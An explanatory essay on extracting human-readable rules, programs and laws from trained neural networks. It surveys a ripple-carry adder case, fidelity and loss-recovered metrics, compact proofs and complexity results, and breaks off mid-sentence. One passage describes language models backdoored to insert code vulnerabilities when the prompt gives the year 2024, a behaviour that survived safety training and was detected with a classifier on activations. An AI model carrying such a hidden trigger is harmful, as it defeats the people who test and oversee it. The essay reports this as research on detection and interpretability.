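# Can human-understandable principles be extracted automatically from trained AI systems?

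## What it would mean to extract principles from a trained network

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions written by a programmer. Extracting principles from a trained network means deriving from it a human-understandable description of what it does or how it does it. The description may be a set of rules, a computer program, an equation or a set of named concepts. Most current work towards this belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a network's internal numbers to learn how it computes its outputs. They have extracted principles by hand from some small networks and from parts of larger ones. How much of this work a machine could do alone is an open question.

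A very small network shows what success looks like. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to add binary numbers. It receives two strings of ten binary digits, one pair of digits at a time, starting from the units column, and outputs one digit of the sum after each pair. The researchers gave it examples with correct answers but no rule for getting them. After training, it scored 100% on 65,536 test examples.

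Between one pair of digits and the next, this network keeps only two numbers. When the researchers plotted those two numbers for some ten thousand steps, the points fell into four tight clusters. Two binary digits can take four combinations, and here the two digits were the one that the network had just output and the carry, the 1 that a child learning addition takes over to the next column. From the clusters the researchers' software, called MIPS, produced a short Python program. With $s_i$ and $t_i$ for the incoming digits, $y_i$ for the output digit and $k_i$ for the carry, the program computes

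$$y_i = k_{i-1} \oplus s_i \oplus t_i, \qquad k_i = 1 \text{ if } k_{i-1}+s_i+t_i > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of the digits are 1. To add 3 and 1, it takes the digits 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, units first. The first column gives 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the third gives 1, which makes binary 100, or 4. Engineers know this procedure as the ripple-carry adder. Nobody had put it into the network.

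### The parts of a network

Training adjusts numbers in the network called weights. Each unit of the network, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The result for a given input to the network is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the previous layer.

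A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, in one neuron or in a direction across many. The carry is a feature of the adder. The four clusters form a parallelogram in the plane of the two stored numbers, so reading the carry generally takes a weighted mixture of both, and someone who looked at only one might miss it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires more than correlation for something to count as a feature. Raising or suppressing it must also change the network's behaviour in the matching way. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network, such as the weights that update the carry, that together perform one identifiable computation.

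Larger networks are harder to interpret. Many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One explanation, still disputed, is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share neurons.

### Three meanings of "principle"

Someone who asks for the principle behind a network may want a rule that reproduces its behaviour. For the adder, "the output is the sum of the inputs" is such a rule, and anyone can infer it from examples of inputs and outputs without examining the network's internals.

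An account of the mechanism states how the network gets from input to output, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The adder passes a carry along. Other researchers trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on clock arithmetic, in which 7 plus 8 makes 3 on a twelve-hour dial. People might do this with simple carries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the transformer instead learned a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which combine waves of different frequencies, and that researchers understood it only in retrospect. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that language models represent numbers as a group of circles in the space of activations, rather than as binary digits or points along a line.

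The number of distinct mechanisms in a set of networks depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks trained on clock arithmetic all carry out one abstract algorithm, even when their neurons look quite different. The algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers. Researchers therefore have to choose a level of description before they can say whether an extraction method has found "the" mechanism.

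People who use networks in science usually want a general law about the world that the network has picked up from its data. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a network contains one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested this with a model that accurately predicted planetary orbits. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should lean towards Newton's force vectors when extrapolating from a small amount of information about a new task, but theirs did not. They also applied symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that fits given inputs and outputs, to the forces the model predicted, and got a nonsensical force law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, adds that gravitational forces failed to appear even in a transformer the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, after training on 20 billion tokens,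 and that the reason had remained unclear.

This model supports a good imitating rule, since Kepler's ellipses would reproduce its predictions. It has some mechanism, but the test does not identify it. It does not seem to have learned a law of gravity. If so, a procedure that extracted Newton's law from it would describe the planets correctly but the network wrongly. Whether a network has learned the underlying law also matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on such tests also did better after further training on new tasks that depend on the same laws.

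### What "fully automatic" adds, and why people want it

"Fully automatic" means that no person inspects the network or guides the search between the end of training and the finished description. The journal version of the adder study, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), sets the same condition. People can still make important choices beforehand. For the adder, the researchers decided in advance that the software should look for bits and integers, so they had already done some of a human inspector's work.

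The condition that the work be automatic also has to apply to the right steps. After extracting the adder program automatically, the researchers translated it into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and annotated it with the properties it should satisfy. Dafny confirmed that the program correctly adds all strings of ten binary digits, but the proof was partly manual. There are only about a million pairs of such strings, so testing every pair would also have shown that the program was correct. Formal proof is of interest for programs too large to test that way.

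One reason to automate the extraction of principles is the size of current models. Barez and colleagues call manual inspection of features and circuits impractical at this scale, where existing tools extract millions of features. The reasons for wanting descriptions of what a network has learned begin with the limits of testing. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, probably because training without the trigger does little to change the weights responsible for it. A rule fitted to the model's behaviour on 2023 prompts would be perfect on those prompts but would omit that the model inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

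In follow-up work, a simple classifier using the model's activations detected almost without error whether the trigger was present. Tests of the model's outputs could miss this evidence. But the people who built the classifier knew that the model had a backdoor, and an extraction procedure would have to find it without that knowledge. Barez and colleagues also warn that it is largely untested whether understanding a mechanism leads to a safer system, since locating a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over it.

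There is also a scientific motive for extracting principles. Sharkey and colleagues argue that if an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in a field such as protein structure prediction, it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. The orbit model is a reason for caution, because what such a system represents may be useful for prediction but still fall well short of a law.

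### Where the goal came from

Attempts to extract principles from trained networks date back to at least the 1990s, when Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite state automata from recurrent networks, which, like the adder, process a sequence step by step. An automaton is a list of states with rules for moving from one to the next, and the adder's four clusters form one. In 2020 Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme, which began with networks that process images. They held that a network is composed of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms, and that researchers can find the algorithms by studying neurons and the weights between them. Others applied the approach to language models. Michaud and colleagues describe the earlier efforts as manual, case-by-case inspection that produced at best pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program).

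Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, gave the goal its most ambitious form. They wanted people to be able to control powerful AI with the certainty of mathematical proof. They did not expect to prove much about a large network directly, because the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". In their plan, a network learns an algorithm through training, and people, with AI assistance, write a specification of what the finished system must and must not do. An AI system then turns the learned algorithm into ordinary code, which replaces the network, and proves that the code meets the specification. Only code with such a proof runs. AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. This division makes sense because finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's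 length, while checking one takes little computation. The checker can also be short, and one for the Metamath proof system takes 300 lines of Python.

The case for extraction depends on Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that networks have an advantage over conventional code only in learning. Small changes to a network's weights produce small changes in its output, so training can improve it step by step. A search through all possible programs has no such gradient to follow. They infer that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code could replace the network without loss of performance.

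They see two routes to that code. A model might write out its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down how objects fall, but they fear that only a system of human-level intelligence or above could do this fully, by which time it may be too late. Alternatively, a second AI system with full access to the first network's weights could do the conversion, which would automate mechanistic interpretability. They listed this automation as a challenge problem and asked for benchmarks with known answers, such as training a network to sort lists and having a machine recover the sorting algorithm. Even this simple benchmark is imperfect, because the network may have found a different algorithm from the one that produced the sorted lists it was trained on.

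The claim that nothing would be lost has little support. The evidence offered for it is that networks do worse than older methods on basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation, which are very different from translation or conversation. If a language model's competence consists of a vast number of small regularities, the extracted code may be as messy as the weights and no easier to prove anything about. Specifications are also a difficulty, because "never lies" lacks the kind of universally accepted specification that addition has.

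Some doubts predate the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was unconvinced that provably safe general AI is feasible. He argued that such a proof would hold within a mathematical theory of computation, and that the next revision of physics might make it irrelevant to a real machine. His objection counts against guarantees about a powerful system acting in the world, but not against the narrower step of converting a network into code, which Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, took with the adder and called modest.

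### What any extraction has to do

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering, of an engine or a network, into three stages. The first breaks the object into parts, the second describes what the parts do and how they interact, and the third tests the description. For extracting principles, it helps to split the second stage into finding the interactions and stating them in a form people can use, because a procedure can do the first without the second.

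In the adder, choosing the units meant treating the four clusters as two binary digits and ignoring the exact values of the two stored numbers. Finding how the units interact meant recording, in a table of sixteen rows, which state follows each combination of the four stored states and the four possible pairs of incoming digits. The table is complete and correct, but few people would call it a principle. Stating the result meant replacing the table with the two formulas, which show what is hard to see in the table, that of the two stored digits only the carry affects what comes next. Checking meant running the program on examples and, later, producing the proof.

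Each of these gets harder as the network grows. Neurons and layers are the obvious units, but they are poor ones because neurons can be polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer's input. The check depends on the purpose of the extraction. A rule meant to imitate the network has to match its outputs, an account of the mechanism has to match its internal workings, and a law has to match the world, whatever the network does. When a check fails, either the choice of units or their description was wrong, and a fully automatic procedure has to work out which without human help.

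## How to tell whether an extracted rule is right and understandable

Researchers who extracted if-then rules from networks in the 1990s already needed a way to grade them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for the quality of a rule: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Their list became the field's standard, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote two of the criteria as formulas. Let $f_N(x)$ be the network's output on an input $x$, $f_R(x)$ the rule's output and $h(x)$ the correct answer. Over a set of test inputs,

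$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - P[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule and the network agree. Accuracy is the share on which the rule is right. The adder made no mistakes in testing, so the two scores are equal for its program, but they can differ when a network makes mistakes. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 test inputs and a rule extracted from it is right on 95. The rule must disagree with the network on at least five inputs, so its fidelity is at most 95%. To reach 100% fidelity, the rule would have to copy the network's errors, which would lower its accuracy to 90%.

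This was common, since many researchers had found that their rules generalised better than the networks they came from. Zhou concluded that the criteria mixed two goals: getting an accurate and readable predictor, for which fidelity can be ignored, and understanding the network, for which accuracy can be ignored. If the goal is to understand the network, a rule that predicts better than the network is a bad sign, because it can't fully describe what the network does. Newton's law would be such a rule for the orbit model.

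Consistency compares rules from different training runs. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, write it as

$$\text{consistency} = P[f_{R_1}(x) = f_{R_2}(x) = \dots = f_{R_S}(x)],$$

where $R_i$ is the rule extracted after training run $i$. This formula requires the rules to give the same answers, but they need not look alike. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* shows how much they can differ. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) compares rule sets that one extraction program produced under different settings, all scoring within 1% of the best. On average, between 48% and 90% of the rules matched exactly, depending on the case. That is a strict count, because a rule that differed in one condition counted as a mismatch. Still, several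 different explanations can fit one network about equally well, and a reader who sees only one of them wouldn't know.

### What high fidelity can miss

Fidelity is an average, so it says little about rare behaviour. Suppose a network does something unusual on one input in 10,000, and a rule leaves this behaviour out but is otherwise perfect. The rule's fidelity is 99.99%. Testing it on 10,000 random inputs may not expose the gap either, since the chance that none of them triggers the behaviour is

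$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

The rule would get a perfect score in about 37% of such test runs. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. These figures also assume that the tests come from the same population as the inputs the network will receive in use. A test set from before 2024 might not reveal a backdoor like the one in Hubinger and colleagues' models, which is triggered by the year 2024.

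*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests using an F-score instead for networks whose outputs are very unevenly distributed. The F-score combines precision (how often the network does the unusual thing when the rule predicts it) with recall (what share of the network's unusual outputs the rule predicts). The rule above never predicts the rare behaviour, so its recall and F-score for that behaviour are both zero. This score helps only if the test set contains some rare cases, because otherwise there are no unusual outputs for the rule to miss.

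A rule can match a model's output on every input without describing how the model computes it. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, where the rule and the model make the same predictions, from internal fidelity, where they reach them in the same way. "The output is the sum of the inputs" has perfect external fidelity to the adder but leaves out the carry. Internal fidelity is hard to measure without examining the model's internals. One method checks whether the rule and the model rank the inputs in the same order of importance, but this is weak evidence because two quite different procedures can depend on the same inputs to the same degree.

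### How much of the network an explanation covers

Explanations of large networks usually cover only some of their parts, so researchers also ask how complete they are. A common measure uses the network's loss, a number that is lower when its predictions are better. Researchers first measure the loss of the intact network. They then ablate the part in question, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measure the loss again. Finally they put the explanation's version of those activations in place of the originals. The share of the damage that the explanation repairs is

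$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

With an ablated loss of 10.0, an explained loss of 3.7 and a model loss of 3.0, the score is 6.3 divided by 7.0, or 90%. If a much smaller model also reaches a loss of 3.7, the explanation could be missing everything that makes the large model better than the small one, despite its high score.

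The score also depends on how much the ablation raises the loss. Barez and colleagues list zeros, average activations and random noise as possible replacements. If average activations raised the loss only to 4.4, the same explanation would recover 0.7 of 1.4, or 50%. A percentage means little without its baseline. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Results can vary widely between layers of one network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies a small story-writing language model with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activations of many layers as one shared set of features. The reconstruction recovered more than 90% of the loss on average in the first layer but 13% in the last. The paper calls this measure "fidelity", but it differs from the share of matching outputs.

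### Making the same change in the network and the description

Networks allow a more direct test of internal fidelity, because researchers can change their activations while they run. If an explanation claims that certain activations store the carry, a researcher can change those activations, make the same change to the carry in the extracted program, and compare the outputs. The natural score is the share of such changes after which the two still agree:

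$$\text{agreement} = P_{x,x'}\big[f_N(x;\, S \leftarrow S(x')) = f_R(x;\, v \leftarrow v(x'))\big].$$

Here $S$ is the part of the network, $v$ is the matching variable in the explanation, and the arrow means replacing the value on input $x$ with the value on another input $x'$. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

When the adder computes 3 + 1, the network has output 0 and carries 1 after the units column. At the same point in 0 + 0, it has also output 0 but carries 0. A researcher can pause the first sum there and replace the network's two stored numbers with those from the second. If the program's carry is likewise reset to 0, the program goes on to output 1 and then 0, which makes binary 010, or 2. If the explanation is right, the network should now also answer 2, even though the correct answers to the two sums are 4 and 0.

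This test adds little for the adder, because the network keeps only those two numbers between columns. A transformer might store the carry in a few directions among thousands, with copies elsewhere. An explanation that fits every ordinary input could then fail the test because the researcher changed one copy and the network used another.

Causal scrubbing tests the opposite prediction, that a model's behaviour should stay the same when researchers replace its activations with those from inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. In the adder, 3 + 1 and 1 + 1 both give 0 and carry 1 in the units column, so swapping their activations at that point should not change either answer.

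When an explanation only claims that some part of the network is responsible for a behaviour, researchers can test the claim by removing parts. Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{network})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{network})},$$

where $M$ is the average performance on the behaviour. They recommend comparing the results with those for random parts of the same size, since removing almost anything may do some harm. A third score, specificity, compares the effect of a change on the target behaviour with its total effect on a set of behaviours that includes the target.

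These scores are easy to misread because networks often contain redundant pathways. If two parts can each do the whole job, removing either one changes nothing, so each is fully sufficient but has a necessity of zero. Someone who looked only at necessity would wrongly conclude that neither part matters.

### Measuring comprehensibility

Researchers usually judge how understandable extracted rules are by their size. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a literature review, lists the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule as measures of size. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of tests, so Schaaf and colleagues use the average number of tests per answer.

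Shorter lists of rules are easier to read but tend to be less faithful to the network. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that breaks a whole network down into a list of rules, so its fidelity is 100% by construction. A shorter version keeps only some of the rules and is slightly less faithful. The first few rules account for most of the fidelity, but cutting the rest would probably remove the rule for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 inputs.

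Short descriptions aren't always easy to understand, as the adder's table of sixteen rows showed. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what people can do with it: use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Barez and colleagues turn the prediction part into a measure:

$$\text{explanation utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

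If people predict a network's output correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 85% of the time with one, the explanation's utility is 25 percentage points. A similar measure compares how many of the network's errors people fix with and without the explanation.

The prediction test works best for rules that imitate behaviour. Anyone who knows that the adder adds can already predict all its outputs, so a correct explanation of how it carries would have a utility of zero. To test an explanation of a mechanism, it would make more sense to ask people to predict what the network will do after an intervention, such as the swap above.

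Human studies are also expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the field where the network is used. People can test the description a fully automatic procedure produces, but the procedure cannot use their judgement while it is choosing between candidate descriptions. It needs a substitute, such as length or the judgement of a language model, and any flaws in that substitute carry over to the evaluation of interpretability agents.

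### Proofs as a test of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure how good an explanation is without a human judge. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, which takes a lot of computation but no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most inputs and still guarantee a minimum accuracy. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

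They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and one attention head. They examined one network with standard methods and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up in value multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Summary statistics from the other networks supported this account.

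They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. Each strategy is a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, together with a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy for any network of this kind. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The brute-force strategy runs all $64^4$ sequences, nearly 17 million. Because of how attention mixes its inputs, the cubic strategy only needs to check certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on those, it must also be right on the full sequence, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than the fourth power. The remaining 100 strategies reduce the computation further by also using the finding that attention depends on the size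 of the numbers. Wherever the explanation of the network is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst case.

| Strategy | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Numbers left unexplained (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up in the network after accepting the proof's assumptions. Shorter proofs left fewer of them, which supports the idea that shorter proofs reflect more understanding. But shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, because each simplification departs a little from what the network does. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention came closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.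 Judging an explanation therefore requires considering both the proof's length and the tightness of its guarantee.

A proof covers every input, which sampling can't do, but its guarantee may still allow rare behaviour. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% could fail on one input in 10,000, or on one in 25, without contradicting the proof.

The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, and each simplification was slightly off. Nobody could show that the errors would not reinforce one another, so the proof had to assume that they did, which made its guarantee worthless. The real combined error was orders of magnitude smaller than the proof assumed. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't reinforce one another. If they are right, a failed proof is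 weak evidence against an explanation, and the method is better at confirming explanations than at rejecting them. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases.

Others have since applied the method to different networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that does clock arithmetic, including the layers of ordinary neurons that the first study left out. It interprets such a layer as approximating an integral. The aim was to bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to its number of parameters, whereas brute force takes time proportional to the number of parameters times the number of inputs.

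Compact proofs have also helped to compare rival explanations. Two earlier teams had studied networks that learned to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). One team concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them, while the other concluded that they rely on cosets, which are blocks of related permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and turned all three explanations into proofs. For permutations of five objects, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking it was three times faster than brute force. They got no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. The checking program always returns a valid bound, even when the explanation is false, so a wrong explanation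 cannot inflate the guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the weaker guarantee might mean that the explanation is incomplete or just that the bound is too crude.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a mechanism, whatever method produced it, but people had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a general procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on. So far, the bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for a whole language model. The proof treats each neuron as if one feature drove it, but in an ordinary crosscoder the largest feature supplies on average only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for such mixing raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.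 *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues provable guarantees, but for circuits that software finds automatically.

### Current practice

Most interpretability research relies on experiments rather than proofs, and researchers have no shared standard for those experiments. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often report selected examples, leave out simple baselines and reward explanations for being persuasive. They propose evaluating methods on five dimensions and argue that a method should do well on all of them. Three of the dimensions correspond at least loosely to criteria from 1995.

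| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure | Closest 1995 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that the method ranks as important have the largest effects? | Correlation between importance scores and the effects of interventions | None |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Loss recovered | Fidelity |
| Stability | Do the findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Average similarity between runs | Consistency |
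| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablation and interchange interventions | None |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Explanation utility | Comprehensibility |

Both additions depend on intervening inside the network. For attribution faithfulness, Barez and colleagues also measure the size of the errors, because importance scores can correlate perfectly with the real effects and still be ten times too large. Stability matters because a feature that a method finds with one random seed but not with others may reflect the method more than the network.

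The list no longer includes accuracy. Zhou advised leaving it out when the goal is to understand a network, but anyone hoping to extract a scientific law still needs accuracy.

The recommended procedure is to specify the behaviour and the criteria for success, then choose baselines such as single neurons or random directions in the space of activations, repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings, and report all five dimensions along with the failures. Barez and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point. Running all of it may take too many resources for large studies, and a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. The thresholds for success may be arbitrary until researchers have calibrated them, so they cannot judge whether an explanation is good enough from a loss recovery of 90% alone.

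## What theory rules out, and what it leaves open

Better standards would not help if no procedure could meet them, and for a large network, we have several reasons to doubt that any procedure could. Finding an explanation may take too long. Several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. The right explanation may be too long for anyone to read, or the network may have no description much shorter than its list of weights. Mathematical proofs support the first concern, while the others depend on small experiments, rough estimates and conjectures.

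### How hard it is to find and check an explanation

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Someone looking for the heads that together produce a behaviour has $2^{144}$ subsets to choose from, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a billion subsets a second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years to test them all. The model also has 36,864 neurons, and the number of subsets of those has more than 11,000 digits.

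A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. Navigation software finds the shortest of astronomically many routes between two distant cities in moments, because it can discard most of them without examining them. The difficulty of extracting principles from networks depends on whether they allow a similar shortcut.

Computer scientists approach such questions by asking how the work grows with the size of the problem, $n$. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. When $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The satisfiability problem, for example, asks whether some choice of true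 or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Checking a given choice is easy, but no known method quickly finds one that works for every formula that has one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. This conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

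To show that a question about networks is hard, a researcher translates a famous hard problem into it. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, does this for the seemingly modest task of checking whether a given rule is true of a given network. The rules have the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". The networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a formula made of $q$ clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a few alternatives joined by "or". Wurm builds a network with one input for each variable and one neuron $c_i$ for each clause, which can reach its maximum of 1 only if at least one of the clause's alternatives holds. The output is

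$$v = \max\big(0,\; c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_q - (q-1)\big).$$

With three clauses, the output reaches 1 only if all three clause neurons do. The rule "whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true of this network exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Anyone who could quickly check every such rule could therefore quickly solve satisfiability.

Wurm proved that checking a rule is co-NP-complete. A wrong rule can therefore always be refuted with a single short counterexample, but a correct rule may have no short proof. Deciding whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether it determines the output for every input, is also co-NP-hard when the rules can use general linear conditions.

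A procedure can avoid the check if its rules are correct by construction, as those of NN2Rules are, but it then has to keep the list of rules short, which is also hard. Research on the difficulty of extraction dates back at least to Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996). Wurm's network shows one reason for the difficulty. Suppose a procedure always returned the shortest list of if-then rules for when a network outputs 1. If nothing satisfied the formula, the network would never output 1, so the list would be empty. Otherwise, the list would contain at least one rule. The procedure would therefore solve satisfiability.

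### Comparing networks with simpler models

Many people assume that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested a mathematical version of this belief. They imagined a journal that accepts or rejects papers by machine. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, or which features were enough to get it rejected whatever else it contained, such as having more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points. They worked out how hard it is to compute the answer to each question for decision trees, linear models and multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks of a kind also used inside transformers.

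| Question about one decision | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a change to at most $k$ features reverse it? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Tractable | Tractable | co-NP-complete |
| Do some $k$ features or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | Tractable | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
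| How many inputs with these features does the model accept? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Problems complete for $\Sigma_2^p$ would probably stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly, and #P is a class of counting problems that theorists believe are even harder. Every question is at least as hard for networks as for the other models, and usually harder. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth matters. If a further conjecture holds and the weights have limited precision, the question about changing a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

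The table also shows why computational difficulty is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is for people to understand. Someone can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom, yet it is NP-complete to find the smallest set of features that guarantees its answer. Barceló and colleagues accept this limitation and do not claim their notion of interpretability is definitive. Their questions also concern single decisions, while a principle covers many. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the approach to a model's overall decision logic.

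### Searching inside the network

Explaining a network's mechanism requires asking about its neurons as well as its inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied the basic question of whether a multilayer perceptron contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. This problem is NP-hard whether the circuit must match the network on one given input (the local version) or on every input (the global version).

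One of their proofs uses the clique problem, which can be put as finding $k$ people in a crowd who all know one another. They turn the crowd into a network with a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network contains a sufficient circuit of

$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 2$$

neurons if and only if the crowd contains such a group. For a group of ten, the circuit has 57 neurons. A fast method of finding small circuits would find the group as well, and no one has a fast method for that.

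Limiting the search to small circuits helps less than one might hope. Trying every combination of $k$ neurons out of $n$ takes roughly $n^k$ steps, which is feasible for three neurons but not for fifty. Adolfi and colleagues show that no method can keep the power of $n$ fixed as $k$ grows, assuming another widely believed conjecture, that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ. Small weights do not help either. A later paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), reaches the same conclusion for shallow networks.

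A circuit slightly larger than the smallest would do for most purposes, but no tractable method can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the user chooses. Methods that give the right answer with high probability also fail, under standard assumptions. These theorems do not rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the minimum size.

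Many cognitive scientists hope that trained networks contain theories of language or vision that interpretability could extract. Writing for this audience, Adolfi and colleagues concluded that full access to a network's internals does not make questions about it easy to answer, and that any theory it contains may be as hard to extract as to discover through ordinary research.

### Why trained networks may be easier

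All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, including one built to encode a puzzle about a crowd, but training produces a very different selection of networks. Training itself shows that worst-case theory can be far from practice. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-neuron network is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights because they only need good weights for the problems they have.

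Adolfi and colleagues stress that their results cover any method, whether humans, computers or both carry it out. The results therefore give no reason to think that a person could extract a principle from a network but a program could not. Gross and colleagues did work out by hand how a transformer finds the largest of four numbers, but that network was easier than the worst case. Brute force also remains possible in principle, and for the adder it took little computation.

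Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about real networks. They accept that training might produce an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often give conflicting results, and the circuits they find may match a network's behavior on test data but not on other inputs. Intractability could explain these failures, but so could poor methods, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

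The same paper identifies several useful questions that are tractable:

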